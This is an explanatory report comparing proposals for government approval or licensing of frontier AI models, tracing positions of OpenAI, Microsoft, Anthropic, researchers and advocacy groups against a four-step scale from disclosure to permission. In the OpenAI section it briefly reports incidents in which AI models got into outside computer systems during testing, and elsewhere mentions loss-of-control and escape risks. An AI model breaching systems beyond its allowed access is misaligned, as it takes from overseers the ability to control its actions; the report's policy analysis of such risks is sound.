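# Who has backed approval regulation for frontier AI, and how their proposals compare

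## What is approval regulation, and which proposals count as it?

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator has reviewed test results and given permission. Dozens of national and regional regulators apply this approach to new medicines, and the United States also applies it to new aircraft designs. Since 2023, AI executives, researchers, advocacy groups and legislators have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models. A developer would need a government body's permission to release such a model and, in some versions, to train one. The proposals go by several names ("licensing", "pre-deployment approval", "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration), but some proposals given these names would not require anyone's approval.

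Two works treat the idea most fully. Salvador, in *Certified Safe* (2024), proposes an AI regime modeled mainly on aircraft certification. He defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), start from the history and theory of drug regulation and are much more doubtful that approval regulation would suit AI. They define it as regulation in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before moving on to a further activity, such as a release, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

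Approval regulation requires both testing and the power to refuse a product based on the results. If a firm must test its product but nobody can refuse it because of the results, that is only a testing rule. A city's cap on the number of taxis controls entry to a market but involves no testing, so it doesn't count either. The two definitions differ slightly on the burden of proof. Salvador's wording implies that a product with ambiguous results stays off the market, whereas Carpenter and Ezell require only that the decision depend "partially or fully" on the tests, so a regulator could also weigh other things.

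Carpenter and Ezell also explain why the combination has effects that neither half has alone. A firm would usually launch on weaker evidence than the regulator wants, so the prospect of refusal makes it test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator specifies. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, not the regulator's decision. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. A duty to test alone creates much less of this pressure, since a firm can still release a product that tests badly.

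In the United States, a drug company needs the FDA's permission twice. It first applies to test the drug on people (Congressional Research Service, 2012), so control begins during development. Trials then run in three phases, with more subjects in each. The company then files a second application, which under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section must include full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree on a longer period. Nobody may put the drug into interstate commerce until an approval takes effect.

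In aircraft certification, the regulator and the manufacturer settle what the tests must show before testing begins. *How it Works* (2026), a guide from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the process into seven phases. The FAA first sets a "certification basis", the rules the design must meet, including special conditions where the standard rules do not fit. The manufacturer then plans which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show compliance with each regulation. Ground and flight tests follow. If the FAA finds that the design meets the rules, the U.S. Code requires it to issue a type certificate, which approves the design. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to keep building the same airplane.

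### The models in question

A large AI model is, physically, a huge set of numbers, its weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The developer sets them by training: a cluster of specialized chips runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so that 10^26 means a one followed by 26 zeros and 10^25 is a tenth of that. (It is a count and not a speed, although the usual abbreviation, FLOPs, often gets misread as "per second".)

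Legislators like to measure models by training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Salvador lists as another advantage that a regulator could use it to set aside nearly all models without examining them. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes over time. He notes that on one widely used test, the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, did worse than a model from late 2023 with 7 billion.

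A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. It can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarizing a contract and answering questions about chemistry, unlike a system that only reads X-rays or only plays chess. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models usually cost a lot to develop, are open to misuse as well as ordinary use, and pose risks to society at large. The models that qualify keep changing. Salvador used GPT-4 as an example in 2024, but it would no longer qualify. Each bill therefore defines the category in its own way, using criteria such as training compute, money spent or the developer's revenue.

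Deployment means giving anyone outside the developer access to a model. Usually the developer keeps the weights to itself and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can watch for abuse and cut people off. It can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and no one can recall the copies. Internal use is the developer's own use of an unreleased model, for example to write code or help build the next model.

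Some proposals would require permission before training as well as before release, mainly because a model can do harm before it is deployed, either through theft or through the developer's in-house use. A rule that applies only at release covers neither case. This matters less for medicines. An unreleased drug sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, and there is little risk that someone will seize it and put it to other uses. A trained model amounts to a single computer file, and according to Salvador, whoever copies that file has in effect trained the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars.

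### Four steps from disclosure to permission

Proposals for governing frontier models differ most in what the government may do with what it learns. A four-step scale makes them easier to compare.

1. Disclosure and audit. The developer publishes its safety plans, or an outside auditor checks whether it follows them. The developer alone decides when to release.
2. Mandatory testing or reporting before release. The developer must run certain tests, or send the government certain results, before it releases a model. A bad result does not by itself stop the release.
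3. A government power to block or suspend. Release is lawful unless the government forbids it, within a set time or on a set finding. The power may also reach models already in use.
4. No release without permission. Release is unlawful until the government has agreed to it.

Only step 4 is approval regulation in the strict sense, and only if the permission depends on tests. The permission is a license, which a government can grant for a single model or to a developer as a whole. A developer's license may rest on its general practices, with no test of any particular model.

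Existing laws already include examples of the first two steps. California's S.B. 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and disclose whether they used an outside auditor, and Illinois's S.B. 315 requires an outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. That duty, taken alone, belongs on step 2, as did the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which Carpenter and Ezell use as their example of requiring test results without requiring approval. A law can belong on more than one step, for example by combining a duty to test with a power to suspend.

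Step 3, the power to block or suspend, is the step closest to approval. Salvador argues that a regulator that can force a recall, which is one version of this power, also controls the decision to launch in practice, and so is "an approval regulator in all but name". This is presumably because no firm will launch a product it expects to have to withdraw.

The history of American drug law, including the part Salvador tells, is hard to reconcile with this. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 already let the federal government inspect medicines on the market and remove them, but not block them beforehand. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid strep medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people had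 died by the time they finished. The power to remove a product is only as useful as the regulator's knowledge of that product, and nobody had tested this one for toxicity before those deaths.

Congress responded in 1938 with a law under which firms had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Even this was not quite step 4. As the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments* recounts, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened; only in 1962 did Congress require an affirmative decision. The change matters most when the regulator is slow, or short of staff, or simply unsure. By 1962 the agency had received some 13,000 applications, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. Under the 60-day rule, an application that nobody got to in time went through. Under the later rule it waits, and so do patients whom the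 drug would have helped. (The weaker rule was by no means useless. It was in force when an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, rejected thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad.)

If the government does nothing, the developer can release its model under a power to block, but not under a requirement of permission. How much this matters depends on the bill's details. A power to block may work much like approval if the developer must hand over test results and then wait several months before release. An emergency order, which suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent danger, is much less like approval, because no approval stage comes before it and the government may learn of the danger only once the model is in use. Such an order might achieve very little against an open-weight model, because people would already have copies.

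### What counts as support

People who speak in public about AI rules seldom distinguish these steps. Carpenter and Ezell complain that comparisons with the FDA have mostly been vague metaphors, which they find understandable early in a debate but not once actual policies are being considered. Salvador cites proposals in Congress alongside other support for approval regulation, but concedes in a footnote that not all of them are strictly approval schemes. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which future models with significant security implications would be released "after they've been proven safe", which, taken literally, is step 4. CSIS reports that the order issued in June set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. This falls short of even step 1, since nobody has to take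 part.

It is safer to classify proposals by the powers they would give the government than by whether they use the word "license" or mention the FDA. A public statement or legal text counts as backing for approval regulation, or for something close to it, only if it calls for government control over the training or release of the most capable models. A call for a power to block qualifies, even though it falls short of approval in the strict sense. A general call for AI "regulation" does not qualify, because a disclosure law would satisfy it. A call for slower development does not qualify either, because companies could agree among themselves to slow down without a regulator.

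## Which AI companies have asked for it, and do they still?

In May 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked the US government to license the most capable AI models. By May 2025 both had turned against requiring government approval. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for binding safety rules, but not for licensing. Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government stop a release in rare cases.

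| Company | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold (step 4 if a license) | May 2025: government approval would be "disastrous". September 2026: mandatory testing and outside assessment, no license (step 2) |
| Microsoft | A license and a new regulator to issue it (step 4) | May 2025: a warning against "pre-approval requirements" |
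| Anthropic | Safety tests that a new model would have to pass before release (step 4 if a regulator judges the results) | October 2026: a draft bill with a narrow power to block (step 3) |

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he said the government should "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold. The aim was to make companies meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release.

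The request covered development, so it went further than a check at release. But Altman wrote "licensing or registration", and a developer that only has to register a model can release it even if the government objects. Registration alone would therefore belong on step 2.

Altman was less guarded when he spoke. He wanted the government to set up an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke those licenses, as quoted in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings. He also agreed when Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency "that issues licenses and takes them away", according to Pirate Wires (2023).

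The senators then sent Altman follow-up questions. In his replies of June 22, *Questions for the Record* (2023), he said OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. This is OpenAI's firmest endorsement of a license, because the earlier wording had "or" where this has "and". He compared the requirements to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

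But a bank's license covers the whole bank, whereas a drug's approval covers only that drug. Altman's description sounds more like a bank's license: "licensees" would have to assess the risks of their models before deployment and adopt strong safeguards. His answers belong on step 4, since a company without a license could not proceed. But they describe approval regulation in the strict sense only if a regulator would also read each assessment and decide whether that model could be released, which he did not say. He called it an open question how to define the models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

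Six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post about AI far more capable than people in most fields. They wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect systems above a certain threshold, test whether they complied with safety standards and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". Restricting deployment is a step 3 power, although a body that tested every such system before restricting it would come close to step 4. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

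All of these requests were about models that did not exist yet. The three men wrote that the risks of 2023's systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. A license on those terms would not have burdened OpenAI at the time, so the endorsement is rather weak evidence of what the company would accept once its own products needed approval.

That October OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk for a summit hosted by the British government. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, find that it dealt mainly with the company's internal governance, under which OpenAI staff and a safety board shared with Microsoft would review deployments. The British government had asked for voluntary commitments, not ideas about legislation, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI had retreated from supporting approval regulation.

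The retreat is much clearer in 2025. Axios (2025) wrote that by March the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. On May 8 Altman testified again, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2025).

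Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman arguably rejected only a heavy-handed form of approval. Lima-Strong, however, reads the answer too broadly, summarizing it as a rejection of any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. Altman went on to say that America should avoid rules that hold its companies back on computing power, algorithms or data, or stop them from building the products people want. He made no exception for the most capable models, the only ones his proposal two years earlier had addressed.

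He did not claim that companies could regulate themselves. Asked directly, he said that "some policy is good", but that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of its going too far. This is the nearest he came to explaining his change of mind. (He then mentioned airplanes as a product that people trust without testing it themselves. It was an odd example to choose, given that the FAA has to approve the design.)

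*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* offers a less flattering explanation, guessing that Altman was representing his business as well as he could and trying to "fit in with the vibes", which had changed a great deal. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) points out that another party was now in power. Even Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. Altman may well have changed his mind for the reason he gave, but he also had nothing to gain that day from defending a license requirement.

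In 2026 OpenAI moved back toward binding rules. Its short June announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), called for a federal framework built on existing state laws and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a critical markup that appears from its title and contents to concern this blueprint. It notes that developers would have to let CAISI evaluate a model before release, but that the evaluator "cannot block deployment" and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

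This is step 2. It is weaker than the American drug law of 1938, which also let a product through if the regulator ran out of time, but allowed the regulator to reject it before then.

OpenAI made its main statement of the year on September 9, after several incidents in which AI models, including its own, got into outside computer systems during testing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation." His list includes common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents, but no license or other form of government approval.

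Lehane did not ask Congress to require a gate before deployment, but The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests. A legal gate of that kind could amount to approval. The only gate Lehane mentions is one OpenAI had set up for itself, to check whether its model Astra behaved as intended before more of its own staff used it.

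He came closest to proposing a government power to stop a model when he wrote that governments should "establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". If a law let someone enforce such a bar, the proposal would reach step 3. He did not say who would decide whether a model met the bar, or whether anyone could compel the developer to stop if it didn't. He also said that OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially raise" safety standards even if it would have designed them differently, so the company may be willing to accept more regulation than it asks for.

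### Microsoft

Microsoft endorsed licensing more firmly than OpenAI in some ways. In a May 2023 report, Microsoft wrote that it would "support the establishment of a new regulator to bring this licensing regime to life", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Support for Licensing* (2023). The company proposed licensing both highly capable models and the data centers that run them.

The report also gave more detail on what a license would involve. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities and have insiders and outsiders test it extensively before release, with "multiple checkpoints along the way". This is approval regulation if the regulator could refuse to let a developer past a checkpoint, which is presumably what the checkpoints are for.

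Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, backed licensing soon after Altman did in 2023, according to Brookings. Two years later, when Cruz asked the whole panel at the Commerce Committee hearing about prior approval, Smith agreed with Altman's answer. "We have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements," he said, because they would slow innovation. He still wanted industry to draft standards and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to adopt them. Altman didn't think the agency was needed for this, though he said it could help.

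Smith's reversal is more striking than Altman's, because Microsoft had asked outright for a new regulator, while Altman had only urged the government, in his prepared statement, to "consider" licensing.

### Anthropic

Salvador counts the July 2023 testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as support for approval regulation. Amodei wanted to require new models to pass safety tests before release. This is effectively step 4 if the government judges the results, but if the developer judges them, it still decides when to release.

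Anthropic's current position is clearer. In June 2026 it published a set of proposals called the "Advanced AI Framework", which it later turned into a draft bill. Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic's representatives had been quietly circulating the draft in Congress, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. A company spokesperson said the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". It would also require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluation.

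The duties to test and disclose belong on steps 1 and 2, and the power to block is a narrow version of step 3. The government could use that power only if it persuaded a judge that there was an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage. If the evidence about a model were ambiguous, the model would be released, whereas under a rule that models must pass safety tests it would presumably be held back.

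This power is much like an emergency order because it requires imminent danger. The main difference is that outside evaluators would have to report such a danger promptly, so officials might hear of it before anyone was hurt, a warning the FDA didn't have in 1937.

CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had. He also thought it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer.

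His comparison bears on a dispute about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. A state legislator who agrees with Bullock could reasonably ask why the stronger bill shouldn't override state rules instead.

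The draft would also restrict the government by forbidding any federal body other than the Commerce Department from seeking a model's suspension. In June 2026 the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the company has an obvious interest in rules about who can do this and on what grounds, though that doesn't make the bill a bad one. By supporting the bill, Anthropic is backing both a power to block models and limits on a power the government has already used.

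The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. Anthropic could still revise or drop it.

In September, a month before the bill became public, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. Companies can do that without giving a regulator any say, so his call did not amount to support for approval regulation. The same is true of OpenAI's promise, in Lehane's post, to "slow or stop" work on systems that it cannot make safe enough, because OpenAI itself would decide when to do so.

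### IBM, Google and Meta

Other large companies did not join the call for licenses in 2023. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified at the same May hearing as Altman (Hendrix, 2023). IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. That approach rules out a license for general-purpose models almost by definition, because such a model has no particular use until somebody applies it.

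Google supported regulation in general terms. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI is "too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well", which Brookings quotes as a sign that the industry had come around to regulation. His statement is compatible with every step on the scale. But in a June 2023 filing to the Commerce Department, Google preferred to leave oversight to each industry's existing regulators, with guidance from a central standards agency, and opposed a new department for AI. That position was largely incompatible with the licensing agency that Altman wanted.

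Meta had a commercial reason to be wary of approval regulation. Brookings notes that Meta had built its strategy around releasing the weights of its LLaMA models. An approval requirement would burden such a company more than others, because a regulator has good reason to be stricter about a model that nobody can recall once its weights are public.

OpenAI has since taken up part of this concern. It signed an open letter supporting American open-weight models, and Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". But a federal law that exempted open-weight models at the frontier would leave out the models that nobody can withdraw after release. He avoided this problem by saying that most open models do not compete at the frontier, which is true, but some could.

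### Do large companies want licenses to shut out rivals?

Many people suspected from the beginning that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licenses in order to keep competitors out. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, made the case in the Brookings essay. (Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, which says that donations did not influence the piece.)

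Wheeler argued from his experience with the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. A license excludes whoever doesn't have one, and he found that the companies holding the valuable ones became something close to monopolies. Their economic power brought them political power, which they used to weaken the duties attached to their licenses, such as providing a diversity of voices, until the system mainly protected their own business interests. He expected a license for "Big AI" to enrich incumbents in the same way.

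A weakness of the comparison is that radio frequencies are scarce. Two stations can't broadcast on the same one in the same place, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away however good they are, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer whose model passed. In this respect spectrum licensing is much more like a city's cap on taxis than like drug approval, and we can't learn much from its history about a regime based on tests.

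Wheeler himself praises a different FCC program that looks more relevant. It requires any device that emits a radio signal to meet the agency's technical standards, and he recalls that this included a Tickle Me Elmo doll. People don't generally see the requirement as a way to protect established toymakers.

His point about cost does apply here, because a rich company can more easily bear the tests, paperwork and waiting. The Next Web made this complaint about OpenAI's list of September 2026, calling it "a compliance floor that a large company steps over" while a smaller one has to build a department to reach it.

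The usual reply is that a high threshold spares small firms altogether. Companies that can afford to train models above it can presumably also afford to test them. OpenAI has consistently supported such a threshold, even as its other positions changed. Altman told the 2023 hearing that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). The superintelligence post ruled out "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" below the threshold. Lehane would apply frontier rules only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Anthropic's framework also covers only the largest developers, as Baker Botts reports.

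This reply works well for startups and university researchers, but less well for a company just below the frontier that is trying to reach it, which is the rival an incumbent would most like to stop. Such a company would first have to deal with the regulator just as it became a serious competitor, and a delay of some months might hurt it more than the cost of the tests would.

Wheeler also objected that a threshold would cover too little. He predicted "pirate AI", built on free models that fall below the threshold but are good enough for many harmful purposes. He compared it to an illegal radio station that the FCC once found in a Brooklyn attic, made up of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. But the easier it is to get a useful model for free, the fewer competitors a license on the largest models can shut out, which gives him less reason to worry about monopoly.

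The companies' later conduct is probably better evidence about their motives than any of these arguments. If OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted licenses mainly to exclude rivals, we would expect them to have kept asking. By May 2025 they had new rivals, and one senator at the hearing raised the spread of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's. Altman answered by promising an open model from OpenAI, and both companies spoke against prior approval. This isn't conclusive, since an American license might have done little against a developer in China. But a license would also have let a regulator hold back OpenAI's next release, and a delay would have harmed the company much more by then, because more than 500 million people were using its chatbot every week.

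A simpler explanation, which fits the record better, is that the companies tend to support rules that place little burden on them at the time. In 2023, a license requirement for future models placed no immediate burden on them. In 2025, when the Commerce Committee's leadership wanted hardly any rules, the companies asked for hardly any. The Next Web observes that a well-funded frontier developer already does everything on OpenAI's 2026 list. The companies may still be sincere, since a company that believes in a practice will usually have adopted it already and may want its competitors to adopt it too. But approval regulation is bound to place some burden on the leading developers, because a regulator that never refused or delayed them would hardly be regulating. Their support for it would therefore probably weaken as it came closer to becoming law.

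OpenAI's choices among state laws suggest the same. It has endorsed laws on safety frameworks, audits and independent assessment in several states. In the week of Lehane's post, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal sanctions that included a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. OpenAI had said nothing about the proposal, according to The Next Web. Brockman uses his own money, not OpenAI's, to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in the Florida governor's race. But he is also one of the three men who wrote in 2023 that an international authority should be able to restrict the deployment of the most powerful systems.

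Large developers may gain an advantage over rivals even without a licensing system, if they can help write the tests. There are no agreed methods yet for measuring some of the gravest risks, such as a model's escape from human control. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would have CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies it will be evaluating. It would be hard to do this without the companies, because they have knowledge that the government lacks. But a developer that helped design a test will find it easier to pass than a newcomer will, whether the test is part of a licensing system or a mandatory testing regime without licenses.

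## Which researchers and advocacy groups have asked for it?

The head of a research organization asked Congress for a licensing regime about four weeks before OpenAI did, and several advocacy groups still want one now that the companies have backed away from the idea. The strictest proposals would have the government license the training of powerful models, while others call for a safety review before release or only a temporary power to restrict a model. In polls, most Americans favor reviewing AI before release, but few of the questions make clear whether the government could refuse permission.

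### Testimony to the Senate in 2023

On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organization RAND, told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "I think we need a licensing regime." He wanted controls on the models companies were building, the computing power they used and the trained models some of them were publishing. He said the government should be able to say that a model above a certain size and capability can't be freely shared around the world, "including to our competitors", and that such a model must have guarantees of security before deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes his remarks at length.

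This belongs on step 4, but Matheny's concern differed somewhat from a drug regulator's. He worried mainly that others might get hold of a model, such as a rival country or someone who would misuse it. A developer could address much of that concern by guarding the model's weights well, regardless of how the model did in tests. His regime would be approval regulation in the strict sense only if the guarantees also rested on experiments, and he did not say they would.

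Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside Altman that May. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*. Marcus first proposed a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment". He also wanted an agency that would monitor how systems performed in the real world and could recall flawed ones, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023).

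Marcus was therefore asking for step 4 and for a recall power, which belongs on step 3. The word "widespread" would have let a developer try a model on a limited number of people first, much as drug companies do in trials. In remarks in Time's *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, he called for a "clinical trial-like safety evaluation" in which independent scientists would get access before a wide release. He wanted the scientists to "hold the companies' feet to the fire", so distrust of the companies was a large part of his case.

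Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, added that companies should pay for inspections and that there should be some way to enforce compliance. He also admitted that he didn't immediately see a way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers. A regulator that insisted on a guarantee would have to reject every chatbot, so his comparison with the FDA works only if the regulator weighs risks against benefits, as he had proposed. By 2024, GeekWire reports, he was asking for an approval process for any new form of AI "that has considerable risks", which would require someone to decide which risks were considerable before the review could start.

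Two of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified that July at the same hearing as Amodei. They were more concerned about future systems than about the chatbots of 2023. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described his research problem as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

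Bengio and Russell later called conditionally for licenses. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, they and their co-authors wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, and to halt development if worrying abilities appeared. Licensing development is step 4, which applies before training. But "be prepared to" is weaker than a request to start now. Like Altman's proposal, theirs was about models that did not exist yet, although the professors, unlike Altman, had no product of their own to protect from the rule.

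In October 2025 Bengio and Russell signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Like an approval scheme, the statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, but it doesn't count as approval regulation because it names no regulator or tests.

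### Two papers on licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, four of whom listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft. These affiliations do not show that the companies endorse licensing, mainly because the paper does not recommend licensing outright. It also carries a note that the authors do not all endorse every claim in it and that their participation does not imply their employers' endorsement.

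Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for regulating frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models spread quickly. When Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, people posted the weights on several websites within a week. The paper considers voluntary certification, which Anderljung and colleagues think is unlikely to be enough, and a supervisory authority that could punish developers for breaking safety standards.

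Licensing is their most stringent option, "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, ways of testing models against them, and expert staff, because companies can easily capture a regulator that knows much less than they do.

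The LLaMA leak shows why they still took licensing seriously. A fine comes after the harm, and it cannot undo the release of a model whose weights are already on the internet. But this argument is strongest for models that are both dangerous and easy to copy, and it gives little reason to license harmless ones.

The paper compares AI licensing to the government permission required in four other industries. Altman listed the same four in his written answers to senators, so his staff may well have drawn on the paper or an early draft. He left out most of the paper's caution, and he did not say that licensing should wait for evidence that other approaches had fallen short.

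Salvador argues directly for approval regulation in *Certified Safe*. He also worries about misuse and loss of control, and he adds reasons to expect companies to take too many risks if left to themselves. Competition pushes them to skimp on safety, and they get the rewards of a risky model while everyone else shares the danger. Their internal governance hasn't been a reliable check, and thieves have much to gain from stealing a model.

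He also points to harms that AI already causes, including racist stereotyping, fake pornographic images of real people and more convincing email scams. These are good reasons to regulate AI but weaker reasons for his scheme, because it would cover only models above a high threshold of training compute, and many smaller models can produce a fake image or write a scam email.

Salvador also doesn't think a regulator could start work immediately. He wants researchers, companies and agencies to improve their tests first, and policymakers to begin specifying what makes a model ready for release. In practice this brings him closer to Anderljung and colleagues than his conclusion suggests, though he regards approval as the goal of this preparation, while they regard it as something governments might need if milder measures fail.

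Agreement on testing is much easier to find. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent at least somewhat agreed that leading AI companies should assess the risks of a model before deploying it. A company can do that and then release the model whatever it finds, so the survey doesn't show how many of the experts would give a regulator the final decision.

### Advocacy groups and their reasons

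The strictest demands come from people who fear that humans will lose control of AI. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an independent agency to license frontier developers and protect the public "before, during, and after development". It cites warnings from AI executives, Nobel laureates and national security experts that AI could cause human extinction. People with this fear have good reason to want controls before training as well as before release.

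ControlAI also wants outright bans. It says AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks", so no license could authorize a model that does. The group is in effect asking for approval regulation below that level and a ban above it, and its longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), goes in the same direction. Read literally, its brief would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, although developers already use their models to help build the next ones.

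Two American proposals for approval regulation came out in 2024. The State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI, a small company, which recommended a new agency to license the training of models above a compute threshold. Gladstone mainly feared that people would turn AI into a weapon and that developers would lose control of it. The State Department did not adopt the recommendations as its own views. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, a draft for legislators to take up, that would require developers of the most dangerous systems to get a federal permit.

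The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes itself as a think tank with more than 20 full-time staff that has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks. It called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it was behind the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute is an influential voice for restricting frontier AI, but neither appeal is a call for licensing, since neither a pause nor a ban needs a regulator.

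Other groups came to the idea through drug regulation. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop and published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, drew lessons from the FDA for large general-purpose models. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, called pre-market approval "potentially the most powerful stage of regulatory intervention". It did not go as far as demanding a license for every frontier model, and it thought FDA-style rules might suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others.

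AI Now was at least as interested in the information that companies would have to disclose to get approval, since outsiders know little about how AI is built or even who is in the market. The group also wanted clear evidence of AI's benefits. It reasoned that AI will always carry some risk of harm, so a regulator needs this evidence to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

This is a heavier demand than ControlAI's in one respect, because developers would have to show a benefit. Drug companies have to do so too, but a medicine is meant for a particular condition. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and it may be excellent at one and useless at another. A regulator would have to choose which benefits counted, or leave that judgment to customers and assess only safety.

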